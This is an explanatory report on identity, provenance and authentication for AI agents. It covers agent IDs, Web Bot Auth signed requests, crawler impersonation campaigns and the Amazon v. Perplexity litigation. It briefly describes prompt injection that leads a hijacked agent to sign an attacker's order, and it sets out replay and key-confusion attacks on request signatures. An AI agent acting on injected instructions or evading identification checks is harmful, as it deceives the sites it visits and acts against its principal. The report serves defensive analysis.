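# Trust, provenance and identity in networks of AI agents

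## What identity, provenance and trust mean among AI agents

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that takes actions, such as browsing, buying or calling other software, towards a goal. Unlike a chatbot, which only answers its user, an agent also acts outside the conversation, and it can work from a loose instruction ("find me a cheap hotel near the station") without a script for each step. The operator is the company or person that runs the agent, and the principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. When a traveller asks a travel company's agent to book a room, the company is the operator and the traveller is the principal. A programmer who runs an agent on her own laptop for her own errands is both operator and principal.

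The hotel at the other end may never have dealt with either of them, and it often cannot tell that an agent is calling. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that most do not disclose by default that they are AI. Gizmodo's report on the Index puts the number at 21; only seven published stable names and network addresses that a website could use to check their traffic. The Index drew on public documents and companies' replies and did not test the agents, so it could have missed undocumented disclosures.

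Engineers and standards bodies have responded with proposals for shared identity and provenance. Identity here means what lets others recognise an agent, its operator or its principal as the same party from one interaction to the next. Provenance is a checkable record of where software or content came from and how it has changed since.

### Five questions inside one word

A hotel that asks "who is this agent?" could want any of five answers:

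1. Which software is it? The travel company's booking agent, version 4.
2. Which running copy? The session that opened at 9:14 for this traveller, out of a thousand open at that moment.
3. Who operates it? The travel company.
4. Whom does it act for? The traveller.
5. What may it do? Book one room for up to 150 euros, and nothing else.

The running copy matters because copies of the same software behave differently. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses "instance" to mean one user's session and its history. According to the paper, instances diverge because users instruct them differently, they malfunction, or attackers hijack them. Attackers usually do this by prompt injection, which means placing text where an AI system will read it and wording it so that the system treats it as an instruction. A hotel that cannot tell a hijacked copy from the others has to block all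 of them or none.

Different technical objects establish different things about an agent, and Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, warn that confusing them leads to mismatched solutions. A numerical fingerprint of a model's weights (the learned numbers that produce its behaviour) can identify the trained model, but not the instructions and tools that a company has added to it. A short-lived certificate can identify one running process on one machine, while a separate grant gives an agent the authority to act for somebody.

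Identity and permission are separate matters. Authentication checks who is making a request, and authorization decides what that party may do. After a meeting of the IETF, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, Flanagan wrote in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026) that knowing which software is making a request reveals very little about whether to grant the request. A service can also establish that an agent has authority without learning who gave it, much as a cinema usher checks a ticket without asking for a name. Even the basic design is still unsettled. In February 2026, the NCCoE, a US government centre, asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* whether the data that identify an agent should be fixed or should last only as long as a task.

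### How a stranger checks a signed message

A digital signature is a value computed with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check it. The operator generates the two keys together, publishes the public key and keeps the private key secret.

RSA, an old signature scheme, works in miniature with numbers small enough for a pocket calculator. Suppose the travel company publishes the pair (33, 3) as its public key and keeps the number 7 as its private key. Its agent writes "Reserve one double room, 3 March". A hash function, which is a public recipe for turning any text into a number, gives 4 for this message. To sign, the agent raises 4 to the power 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder:

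4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves 16.

The agent sends the message together with the signature, 16. The hotel has never met this agent. It runs the same hash function on the message and also gets 4. Then it raises the signature to the public power:

16³ = 4,096, which leaves 4 after division by 33.

The two results agree, so the signature is valid. If somebody had changed the date in transit, the hash would have been a different number, such as 9, and the check would have failed. Anyone can break this toy version by factoring 33 into 3 and 11 and using those factors to compute the private key. Real RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which nobody knows how to factor quickly enough to be useful, and many newer systems use different mathematics.

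Some agents' requests already include signatures of this kind. The software developer Simon Willison logged a visit to his website by OpenAI's ChatGPT agent. The request was signed, but the line identifying the browser looked like ordinary Chrome on a Mac.

The hotel still has to find out whose key it used to check the signature. A fraudster can generate a key pair, claim to be the travel company and produce signatures that pass every check. To prevent this, the company can publish its key at its own web address. It can also present a credential, which is a signed statement by an issuer about the credential's holder, for example that this key belongs to this registered company. The hotel checks the issuer's signature in the same way, so it needs the issuer's key. That key has to be verified too, and so on up to a root of trust, the party or key that all other checks in the system depend on.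 Somebody has to choose that root because it can't be determined by calculation.

Most agents today carry a simpler credential, such as a token, which is a short piece of data that a program presents to gain access, or an API key, which is a fixed password for programs. *Back to the Future*, from the US standards agency NIST, points out that API keys and ordinary tokens do not prove identity, because anyone who obtains the string can present it, and that developers often leave them in plain text in configuration files and logs. A private key can stay on the operator's machine, because the hotel needs only the signature. Newer standards tie a token to such a key, so a thief who copies only the token gains little.

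Keys still leak, and the operator then needs revocation, which means withdrawing a key, credential or permission before it expires. Revocation works only if the hotel learns of it, so the hotel must check a list or ask the issuer when the booking is made. SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying running programs, reduces the problem by using identity documents that expire quickly.

A valid signature proves only that something with access to the private key signed exactly this text, though people tend to read much more into it. In their 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues list four conditions that must hold before anyone can rely on an agent's ID: it arrived unaltered, its claimed author really wrote it, it belongs to the instance in question, and the recipient trusts the author. Cryptography helps with the first three but not the fourth. Even when all four hold, the ID's content can be wrong.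 The paper notes that OpenAI released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card, the document that describes the model's tests and risks. A signature on the old card would still have been valid. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) finds two further gaps in decentralised identifiers, a web standard for identity that does not depend on a single platform. These identifiers do not verify legal authority to act, and they do not ensure that the agent is unchanged since it received its credential.

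Prompt injection creates a wider gap than any of these. An agent that has read a malicious web page may sign the attacker's order with its genuine key. The hotel then finds the signature valid and makes a booking the traveller never wanted.

### Identity, trustworthiness and two kinds of provenance

Knowing an agent's identity is not enough to predict how it will behave. The ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, treats identity and trustworthiness separately in its plans for new standards. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes recording an agent's reliability separately from the credential that shows its identity and authority. The separation also has a technical reason, since the same model can give different outputs for the same input. As Otsuka and colleagues put it, a credential for what an agent is therefore cannot guarantee what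 it will do.

An auditor's certificate of an agent's good behaviour can mislead if the checks behind it are lax. The company TRUSTe issued privacy seals to websites, often without conducting any checks, and a 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman found that sites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. This was a case of adverse selection, in which a lax certificate attracts the applicants who most need to look respectable. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cites this example, though it favours certification for agents. Anyone relying on a certificate therefore has good reason to ask who tests the agent, and how, before asking who signs the result.

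Provenance also covers both software and content. For software, it records who published the code, which model it uses and what has been altered. For content, it records who took a photograph or wrote an article and what happened to it afterwards. Either can be sound when the other is not. For example, an unaltered agent from a reputable company can read a forged review, and a compromised tool can handle a genuine press release. Neither record shows that a statement is true, because someone can sign a false statement and its provenance will still be accurate.

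Content provenance matters more as agents take over research and advice. People already depend on experts whose work they cannot check. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out that when agents rely on other agents, this chain of dependence grows longer. They want technical provenance systems, along with demonstrated competence, to support trust.

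### The argument from scale

People have managed online for decades with passwords, accounts and card payments. The argument that agents need more than this is based on four features of the technology.

Agents are easy to copy. One configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous processes, and Otsuka and colleagues observe that nobody can enforce uniqueness without tying the software to particular hardware. One party can therefore pose as many, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. A bad reputation also does little to restrain an operator who can easily drop the name and start again under a new one.

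Agents also deal with strangers, in traffic that is already largely automated. Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for millions of websites, put bots at 57.5% of webpage requests in June 2026, according to Fortune (2026); the security firm Thales gave 53% for the year. Both figures cover all automated programs, including older kinds such as scrapers, and there is no standard way to measure bot traffic. The figures show how hard it is to pick out a legitimate agent, but they are almost no help in estimating how many agents there are.

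Agents act quickly, so requiring a person to approve each important step is likely to produce so many requests that the person starts clicking "allow" without reading. NIST compares this to a known attack in which criminals flood a victim's phone with login prompts until the victim accepts one.

Finally, agents pass work along chains. A booking agent may create a sub-agent to compare prices, and that sub-agent may call another company's software. The party at the end of the chain sees only the last caller. Chan and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that the tokens websites commonly use to let one service act on a user's account elsewhere do not link a sub-agent to the agent that created it. This makes incidents harder to trace.

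The four features are real, but they do not show how much harm the lack of identity causes. The survey figures point to a more ordinary problem, which is carelessness inside companies. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as identities of their own, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys. A company can fix this without any worldwide scheme.

### What agent IDs are for, and where they fall short

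The 2025 paper by Chan and colleagues describes what a shared scheme might contain. Identity binding would authenticate a person or company and link that identity to an agent or its actions. The link would not have to be public. An intermediary could hold the name and release it for legal action, just as internet providers can share subscribers' details in a criminal investigation. Certification would let auditors or others make, verify and revoke claims about an agent, such as which tools it can reach. The agent ID would contain a unique identifier for one instance and links to the identity and certification records, much like an aircraft's tail number leads to its maintenance history. A service could use the ID to restrict one harmful agent without restricting others, and investigators could use it to connect activity across several services. Network addresses work badly for this because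 they change and users share them.

The paper describes several limits of agent IDs. An ID is useful only if other parties recognise it, whereas a tool for undoing an agent's mistakes helps its first user immediately. Large firms may profit from IDs that do not work with their competitors'. Attackers can steal IDs. IDs can also expose the people they are meant to protect. If records of an agent's activity leak, attackers learn which agents are worth attacking and which websites they visit, and can plant prompt injections there.

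A bad standard may also be hard to get rid of. The protocol that directs traffic between the internet's networks accepts unverified claims about routes. In 2008, a Pakistani provider trying to block YouTube within Pakistan sent out routing information that brought the site down worldwide. Even so, networks have been slow to adopt a version of the protocol in which such claims can be verified.

In their earlier proposal, from 2024, Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments, with services remaining open to agents without IDs. They recognized that people could lend their IDs, and they hadn't worked out what to do about people who run agents on their own machines, with no company to issue an ID.

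### The case for making do with what exists

A hotel can already protect itself by demanding an account, taking a card number, setting out its terms or refusing a booking. If the agent books the wrong night, the hotel charges the customer, who can raise the error with the travel company. Chan and colleagues concede part of this. They accept that where a service already requires a login, as a bank does, the agent's actions are attributed to the account holder by default, and that a client who commissions code from an unknown agent can test the code. They also accept that linking an agent to a name does not determine who pays for the damage.

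Flanagan thinks that most of the problems are old ones that now arise faster, and that a service may not need to identify the agent at all. She also points out that an agent looking for a flight might reveal a medical condition, a budget and a job interview that the traveller's employer does not know about. A persistent identifier would let different companies combine these details.

NIST proposes that agents have their own identifiers and credentials, bound to whoever operates them and built on existing standards. Otsuka and colleagues disagree and want a design from first principles. For work inside one company, NIST's position is more convincing, since the faults it lists (shared passwords, keys that never expire, overly broad access) all have known remedies. The case for a new design is most plausible for chains of delegation that cross several organisations, where Otsuka and colleagues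 find no deployed standard for verifying who delegated what to whom.

*Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (Technology Policy Institute, 2026) summarises filings to NIST in which Okta, GoDaddy, Cloudflare and others called for agents to have verifiable credentials and fast revocation. They may well be right, but several of these companies sell such services, so their agreement is weak evidence that the services are needed.

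The make-do view is weakest where no account exists and no court can easily reach the operator. The identity view has the most trouble with cases where everyone knows whose agent it is, but the agent still treats a false web page as true. The facts of an incident determine which view describes it. The first things to establish are what failed and which proof was missing. That could be proof of the software, the copy, the operator, the principal, the permission, or the origin of what the agent read. The remaining question is whether that proof would have helped, given who was there to check it and what they could have done with the result.

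## Forged crawler names and signed web requests

A program that requests a web page names itself in a line of text called the User-Agent header. Chrome sends its own name and version. Anthropic's crawler, which collects web pages for the company, sends the name ClaudeBot and a contact address. HTTP, the protocol that carries web requests, has no way to check this line, so anyone can put any name there.

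A crawler's name is worth forging because some websites use it to decide how much access to give. A site owner who wants AI assistants to find her pages may let well-known AI crawlers past her defences, or allow them more requests per minute than an unknown program.

### What the impostors were looking for

From 28 July to 23 August 2026, GreyNoise, a company that records automated scanning of the internet, tracked traffic under six crawler names belonging to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. The traffic came from 824 network addresses, but the requests were so similar in structure that GreyNoise attributed them to the same software. The requests sought files containing passwords and keys, especially the .env file, where many applications keep their database passwords. Anyone can download that file if an administrator has left it in a public folder.

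All four companies publish the addresses their crawlers use, and none of the 824 addresses was on any of the lists. The impostors also never requested robots.txt, the file that sets out a site's rules for automated visitors. Genuine crawlers read that file, and Anthropic's requested it more often than any other. GreyNoise counted 263,849 sessions under the name Google-Extended, which no Google crawler sends. Publishers write that name in robots.txt to opt out of AI training. The forged ClaudeBot line, however, matched Anthropic's exactly, so a filter that reads only the name could not have distinguished them. GreyNoise saw the requests arrive but does not know whether any server returned a file.

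Fastly's *AI Bot Cosplay* gives a larger count, for a single day, 23 September 2026. Fastly delivers and filters web traffic for other companies, and its analysts searched the logs of customers who use its bot-management product. They counted requests that used the name of an AI bot with a published address list, came from an address outside that list and asked for a private file. They found about 6.3 million, from nearly 10,200 addresses. One campaign of roughly 1,600 addresses sent 94% of these requests, nearly all from a single cloud provider. Most of the campaign's addresses rotated through the same dozen AI names while working down a list of 96 file names. Because one campaign sent so many of the requests, the count for another day could be very different. The count also leaves out impostors who only copied ordinary pages.

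Attackers also use the names of consumer agents. In one October week, the security firm Cequence counted 414,210 visits to an online marketplace under the name of a widely used agent, according to Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*. All of the visits went to the sign-in page and ended in an error, because attackers were testing stolen passwords in bulk. Cequence also found a genuine agent that presented itself as an ordinary desktop browser.

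For DataDome's *The AI Agent Identity Crisis*, researchers at another security firm sent a request under a forged ChatGPT-User name to 698,214 websites; 79.7% let it through and 17.8% stopped it. OpenAI publishes the IP addresses that real ChatGPT-User requests come from, so the sites could have checked. DataDome concludes that nearly 80% of websites can't tell a real agent from an impostor, but the test doesn't establish that, because some sites have no reason to check. A bakery that lets anyone read its opening hours would count among the 79.7%. Sending the same request under an unknown name would show how many sites favour ChatGPT's.

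All four firms sell defences against this traffic, and Fastly's article includes a filtering rule for its own customers. GreyNoise's evidence is the easiest to check, since it published the 824 addresses and pointed to the official lists. Forgery also appears to be the exception in the vendors' own figures. Fastly found that most AI bot traffic on its network was genuine. TechIntelPro reports that DataDome recorded 7.9 billion requests from AI agents in January and February 2026, and that PerplexityBot was the name with the highest share of forgeries, at nearly 2.4%. HUMAN Security, also a vendor, put the forged share at 5.7% across 16 crawler names in a two-week study.

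### Checking the address

Sites usually defend against forged names by comparing the sender's network address with the list published by the company it claims to come from. GreyNoise and Fastly both identified impostors this way. A site can also use a reverse DNS lookup to find the name that belongs to an address. Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT agent’s user-agent*, looked up the address of a visitor claiming to be the crawler of the Russian search engine Yandex and got back a name ending in Yandex's domain.

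Identifying a crawler by its published IP addresses works well for a big company with its own servers, but less well for a small agent on rented ones, as Meunier and Major (2026) explain in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. The cloud provider owns the addresses and lists them as its own, the agent's operator lists them again, and neither list does much to identify the service using them. An operator can buy its own addresses, but they are expensive, take specialist knowledge to set up and may have a bad reputation from a previous owner.

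The lists also need upkeep. OpenAI publishes separate lists for three of its programs, and GreyNoise warns that a site with an outdated copy will flag the real crawler as fake. DataDome says some companies leave their lists incomplete. An agent that runs on a customer's own laptop uses the customer's IP address, which no company could put on a list.

An agent cannot always solve the problem by giving its real name either, because websites also use the User-Agent line to decide how to display a page. An agent built on Chrome's software may need to send Chrome's name for pages to work. That may explain why the User-Agent line in the ChatGPT request that Willison logged named Chrome.

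### The three headers of a signed request

Meunier (Cloudflare) and Major (Google) propose a scheme, usually called Web Bot Auth, in which the operator signs each request with a private key and publishes the matching public key at its own web address. An IETF working group adopted their text as a draft on 1 September 2026, and it may still change. Progress has been slow. After its first meeting, the group reported in the IETF's *WebBotAuth Charter* slides that it had no clear view of the scope of its work. It had planned to submit a finished specification by April 2026.

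Suppose that the travel company's agent asks the hotel's website for room prices on 3 March. Besides the usual lines, the request has three new headers:

| Header | What it contains | In this request |
|---|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | The web address where the signer publishes its keys | travel.example |
| Signature-Input | A list of what the signature covers, when it was made and expires, the key's fingerprint, and a tag | Site name and Signature-Agent; 9:14 to 10:14; key ba3e; "web-bot-auth" |
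| Signature | The signature itself | A long string of characters |

The agent does not sign the whole request. It puts together a short text from the parts listed in Signature-Input and signs that text. Simplified, it looks like this:

```
site: hotel.example
signer: travel.example
created 9:14, expires 10:14, key ba3e, tag web-bot-auth
```

The hotel's server then does the following:

1. It reads the Signature-Agent header and finds travel.example.
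2. Unless it has a recent copy of that company's keys, it opens an encrypted connection to travel.example and fetches the list from a fixed location there.
3. It picks the key with the fingerprint ba3e. The fingerprint is a hash of the key, so the server can compute it and need not rely on the label in the list.
4. It puts the short text together again from the request it received, checks the signature against it, and confirms that 10:14 has not passed.

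If everything matches, the hotel can record the visit under travel.example and set rules for that name, such as a limit on price requests per minute.

Trust here depends on the encrypted connection in step 2, which shows that the server reached travel.example and therefore that whoever controls that address published the key. The operator needs a domain name and an ordinary web certificate, but no prior arrangement with the hotel.

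### Copying a signature

The text the agent signed includes the hotel's site but not the page. Suppose an employee at a company that relays the traffic sees the request at 9:20. She copies the three headers onto her own request to cancel a booking. The hotel's server rebuilds the signed text and gets the same result, because the site, signer and times haven't changed. The signature passes, and the hotel attributes the cancellation to the travel company's agent.

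Security engineers call this a replay. The copied headers work for any page and any action on the hotel's site until 10:14. They would fail at another hotel because the signed text includes the site name. A sensible hotel would also ask for a login or a booking code before cancelling anything, but a hotel that treated the signature as permission would be fooled.

Meunier and Major accept this minimal signature as valid but advise agents to sign more of the request. If the agent also signs the method (whether the request reads something or submits it) and the path (which page), the employee can only repeat the same action on the same page. She could still change the details after the question mark in the web address, such as the dates of a stay, unless the agent signs those too. The signature also doesn't cover the body of the request, which usually carries the contents of a form, unless the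 agent adds a hash of it. The draft makes the hash optional because most automated requests only read pages, and a compulsory hash would force agents to hold back data that they would otherwise send as they produce it.

A site can also require a nonce, a value used only once, and reject any it has already seen. But all the site's servers must then share a record of used nonces, which is a burden for a busy site. Giving each signature a short lifetime is simpler. The draft recommends no more than 24 hours, which still leaves a thief plenty of time to reuse a stolen signature.

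OpenAI was already doing more than the minimum in August 2025. The signature on the request that Willison logged covered the site, method and path, included a nonce and expired after one hour. Willison published the complete signature on his blog, but nobody could reuse it after it expired.

### Looking up and replacing keys

Websites store the keys they fetch, which creates another vulnerability if they search the stored keys by fingerprint alone. For example, a fraudster publishes his own key at fraud.example and visits the hotel's website under that name, so the hotel's server saves the key. He later sends a request that names travel.example as the signer but signs it with the same key. The server finds the key by its fingerprint, accepts the signature and attributes the request to the travel company.

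The travel company could not detect or stop this. The hotel's server already has a working key, so it never fetches the company's list, and changing the keys on that list has no effect. Meunier and Major therefore require servers to look up the web address and the key together, so that the fraudster's key is valid only for fraud.example.

Because the address identifies the agent, a site that recognises travel.example will still recognise it after the company changes keys. The company publishes the new key beside the old one, starts signing with the new one, and removes the old one when it expires.

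A stolen key is more of a problem because the draft has no revocation mechanism. The company can delete the key from its list, but each website will accept the thief's signatures until its stored copy of the list expires, which takes a day in the draft's sample list. The company has no channel for warning the sites in the meantime. Sites also can't discard their copies whenever a fetch fails, because a fault at the company's server would then cut off its agent everywhere.

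### What a valid signature leaves open

A hotel can't learn from a valid signature what software an agent uses, which copy is running, who operates it, which principal it acts for or what it is permitted to do. Meunier and Major write that the signature leaves open who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign and whether anyone authorised the request. A registered company or a private individual could control travel.example. The signature does let the hotel recognise a party it dealt with last week and apply what it learned then.

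Even continuity lasts only as long as the operator wants it, because the draft does not try to stop anyone from dropping one address and registering another. Meunier and Major say they designed the protocol for honest clients that want to be recognised.

There may also be no AI behind a request. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can use an authenticated agent identity, just as it can log in with a person's password. A probably more serious problem is that an attacker can work through a genuine agent. DataDome reports that attackers used ChatGPT's infrastructure to attack a website's database and Meta's crawler to look for weaknesses in sites. If those companies had signed the requests, the signatures would have been valid.

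The draft doesn't cover delegation either. Alice's agent may open a page through a browser that another company runs, and both can sign the request. The website then has evidence that the browser forwarded something carrying the agent's signature, but it can't conclude that the agent, let alone Alice, gave the browser authority to act for her.

The most practical gap is that sites can't tell apart the people who share an agent. Everyone who uses ChatGPT's agent arrives under the same address, so a site that relies on that address still has to block all of them or none. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes this problem. Rijo (2026) reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that Cloudflare's Hashed User ID now lets a site act against a single account behind a shared agent. Meunier and Major advise against keys tied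 to individual people because sites could use them for tracking, and a user ID that stayed the same from site to site would create the same risk.

### Who signs and who checks

Staufer and colleagues found that ChatGPT's agent was the only one in their 2025 index that signed its requests. Google has since begun to sign some requests from Google-Agent, which fetches pages when a user asks it to. Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests* reports that Google still advises websites to rely mainly on network addresses, reverse lookups and User-Agent names. Around 12 October 2026, Meta started signing a small number of requests from its Muse agent and one of its crawlers. Meta did not announce the change, but DataDome noticed the signatures, according to *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026).

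More progress has come from the networks that sit in front of websites. Cloudflare runs a programme for signed agents alongside its older one for verified bots. Akamai, another large carrier of web traffic, describes in *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication* how it checks signatures on its own servers before a request reaches the customer's site. DataDome also checks signatures. Customers of these networks can benefit without handling keys themselves. Some payment protocols for agents reuse the same kind of signed request.

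Signatures do little against forged names while so few requests are signed, because an impostor can leave the signature out. An unsigned request that carries Google-Agent's name may be a forgery, or it may be one of the many that Google doesn't sign. Meunier and Major insist that an unsigned request gives a site no information about the sender. A site could reject unsigned requests under a company's name only if the company signed all of its requests and said so publicly. Until then, signatures mainly help sites recognise honest agents.

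Signed requests would also probably have made little difference to the 2026 campaigns. Any site that used the address lists could already expose the impostors that GreyNoise and Fastly counted. Universal signing would have made the check easier and extended it to agents without addresses of their own. The attackers would have lost the advantage of a trusted name but could have continued under another. In the 90 days to 23 August, the software that GreyNoise tracked used more than 1,500 different User-Agent lines, mostly those of ordinary browsers. Keeping password files out of public folders, as GreyNoise recommends, protects them whatever name the visitor gives.

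The marketplace that Cequence studied was in a similar position, because stolen passwords are just as dangerous when the visitor sending them claims to be Chrome. Cequence advises watching what a visitor does. A visitor that only opens the sign-in page and fails to sign in every time is abusive whatever name it uses.

### Could the networks become gatekeepers?

Many website owners will probably leave signature checks to the network that already carries their traffic. That could give a handful of companies a say over which agents reach a large part of the web. Cloudflare registers bots and agents, and Akamai keeps its own bot directory. An operator missing from such lists might be blocked from thousands of sites whose owners have never heard of it. A network could also charge for a place on its list, or favour agents that its partners run. The draft adds to this concern because one of its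 writers works for Cloudflare, which filters traffic, and the other for Google, which runs both crawlers and agents.

The engineers raised this danger at the start. The minutes of the founding meeting in Madrid, the IETF's *Web Bot Auth BOF* (2025), show that Mark Nottingham of Cloudflare included "Avoiding choke points, both for authorization and business decisions" among the requirements he presented. An early *DRAFT Charter* for the working group called for particular attention to barriers facing new bots and websites, and said the architecture "should not introduce any new ‘choke points’" around the identity of automated clients.

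The charter that the IETF approved, published on its page *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, is milder than the early version, which ruled out an outcome. The approved charter commits the group to consider the burden on bots and sites, "taking care to avoid architectural bottlenecks", and to address the effects on the openness of the web in a separate document.

Defenders of the protocol can point out that anyone with a domain name can publish a key and start signing without applying to Cloudflare or anybody else, and that any website can check the signature itself. For a small operator, this is far cheaper than buying network addresses. The draft gives websites no grounds for treating an unsigned visitor worse than before. Akamai lets its customers choose whether to allow, challenge, delay or block a verified bot.

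These are good answers about identification, but they don't settle which operators a website should admit. The charter excludes reputation from the group's work, and the draft leaves admission to each website. A new operator with a valid signature is still unknown to the website. A network that handles traffic to a vast number of sites can judge an unknown operator far better than one hotel can, so the hotel has good reason to follow the network's list. The protocol doesn't prevent the network from admitting only the operators on that list.

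This power predates signatures, though, since the same companies already filter bots. With address lists, a small operator on rented servers has trouble even showing which traffic is its own. A signature at least lets it prove that to the network, or to a website willing to make an exception. The greater risk comes from what companies build on top of signatures, such as user IDs, reputation lists and admission rules. Rijo reports that a new coalition with unnamed members is taking agent identity to the IETF.

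## Amazon v. Perplexity and whether an agent must say it is one

Signed requests help an operator that wants websites to recognise its agent, but the AI company Perplexity did not want Amazon to recognise its Assistant. The Assistant is an optional agent in Perplexity's web browser, Comet, and can shop on Amazon from a customer's own account. Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products had no permission to use the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a User-Agent line that would have let Amazon identify the Assistant and block it.

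Amazon already had most of the information an identity scheme could have provided. The login showed whose account it was, and Amazon knew who made Comet. But it could not tell on a given visit whether the customer or the software was clicking, and it wanted to know so that it could block the software.

### How Comet shops

Suppose a customer asks the Assistant to find a coffee grinder on Amazon:

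1. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the Amazon page in the customer's browser.
2. It sends the screenshot from the customer's computer to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers analyse the screenshot and send back instructions.
4. The browser follows them, for example by requesting a product page from Amazon.

On the facts before the appeals court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. The request in step 4 comes from the customer's network address and logged-in browser, so address lists would not reveal that an agent sent it. *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) quotes the court as saying that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" because it needs the user's direction and Perplexity's instructions.

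### From the lawsuit to the appeal

Amazon sued Perplexity in a federal court in California in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking statute, and a similar state law. The CFAA prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and obtaining information from it. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026), Amazon argued that Perplexity broke this law by failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for somebody and by sending sensitive data to Perplexity's servers. Perplexity called that an "alarming expansion" of a law against breaking and entering.

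On 9 March 2026, the judge granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that barred the Assistant from Amazon while the case went on. She found Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorized the access, even if its customers had. Perplexity appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Within days, two of the court's judges suspended the order, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026).

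At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung said that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy," according to a report carried by Stockopedia. He suggested one in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity uses it to enter Amazon's computers. In another analogy, the customer walks into the shop while Perplexity gives directions by phone. The court's decision of 4 August, which vacated the injunction, is closer to the second.

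### What the Ninth Circuit decided

The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization. The judges took this to mean a person or a company, and they called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Either the customer or Perplexity must therefore have accessed Amazon's computers. To access a computer means to enter it, and only the customer's browser exchanged data with Amazon, so the judges concluded that the customer had entered. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, which did not count as entry. Since Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers, Amazon's refusal of permission could not make it liable under the CFAA.

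An earlier case, Facebook v. Power Ventures, had the opposite outcome, but there the defendant's own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine. The judges in Amazon's case also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary customers to prosecution for using an AI browser.

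Amazon's evidence of harm did not persuade the court either. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the court found the cybersecurity concerns unconvincing, and the claim that the Assistant might miss the best price or product weak and abstract.

The decision depends on technical details that make little difference to a shop, such as whether requests leave from a customer's laptop or a data centre. Perplexity's servers could choose the same steps either way. Cooley's lawyers warn that agents carry more legal risk if they do not relay their traffic through the user's computer. ChatGPT's agent signs its requests, but it works in a browser on a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts. The ruling therefore gives the clearest protection to agents that relay traffic through the user's computer, where they are easy to hide, and leaves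 more doubt about an agent like ChatGPT's, which OpenAI openly identifies.

### What the court left open

The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". A company that controlled its agent more closely, or whose servers contacted the website directly, might still count as accessing the site. The judges did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable under contract or tort law (the law of civil wrongs). They also did not order Amazon to admit agents, so Amazon can still try to block them by technical means.

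They also did not decide whether an agent must identify itself as an agent. They had found that Perplexity did not access Amazon's computers, so they did not need to consider whether failing to disclose the agent made any access unlawful.

A website could try to use its terms of service to require agents to identify themselves, and the court said Amazon remains free to use such terms. The National Law Review recommends that websites consider adding such a requirement. Enforcing a website's terms as a contract has some precedent. LinkedIn failed to stop the data company hiQ under the CFAA, but a court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction.

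Contract claims raise a different problem when it is the customer who agreed to the terms. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what the ruling means for Perplexity's users, since Amazon might have claims against them. He worries that people could accidentally incur serious liability if every website set its own contractual barriers. But he also asks why the law should not support Amazon's clearly stated wish to keep these agents out.

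### The case since August

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the accusation concerns how Comet communicates, it could matter a great deal, because the August decision rested on that.

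At a hearing on 20 November, the judge thought at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December, the judge had dismissed part of the amended suit but let the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). No court has yet made a final ruling on whether Perplexity acted unlawfully.

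### Why shops want to know and agent makers don't want to say

Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse agent the weekend before it filed the new complaint, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. An Amazon spokesperson said that apps which buy from other businesses for customers should "operate openly" and respect a business's decision not to take part. She compared this to the relationship between food delivery apps and restaurants. Amazon also objected that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that it kept passwords and payment details in secure storage and that the agent could not see them.

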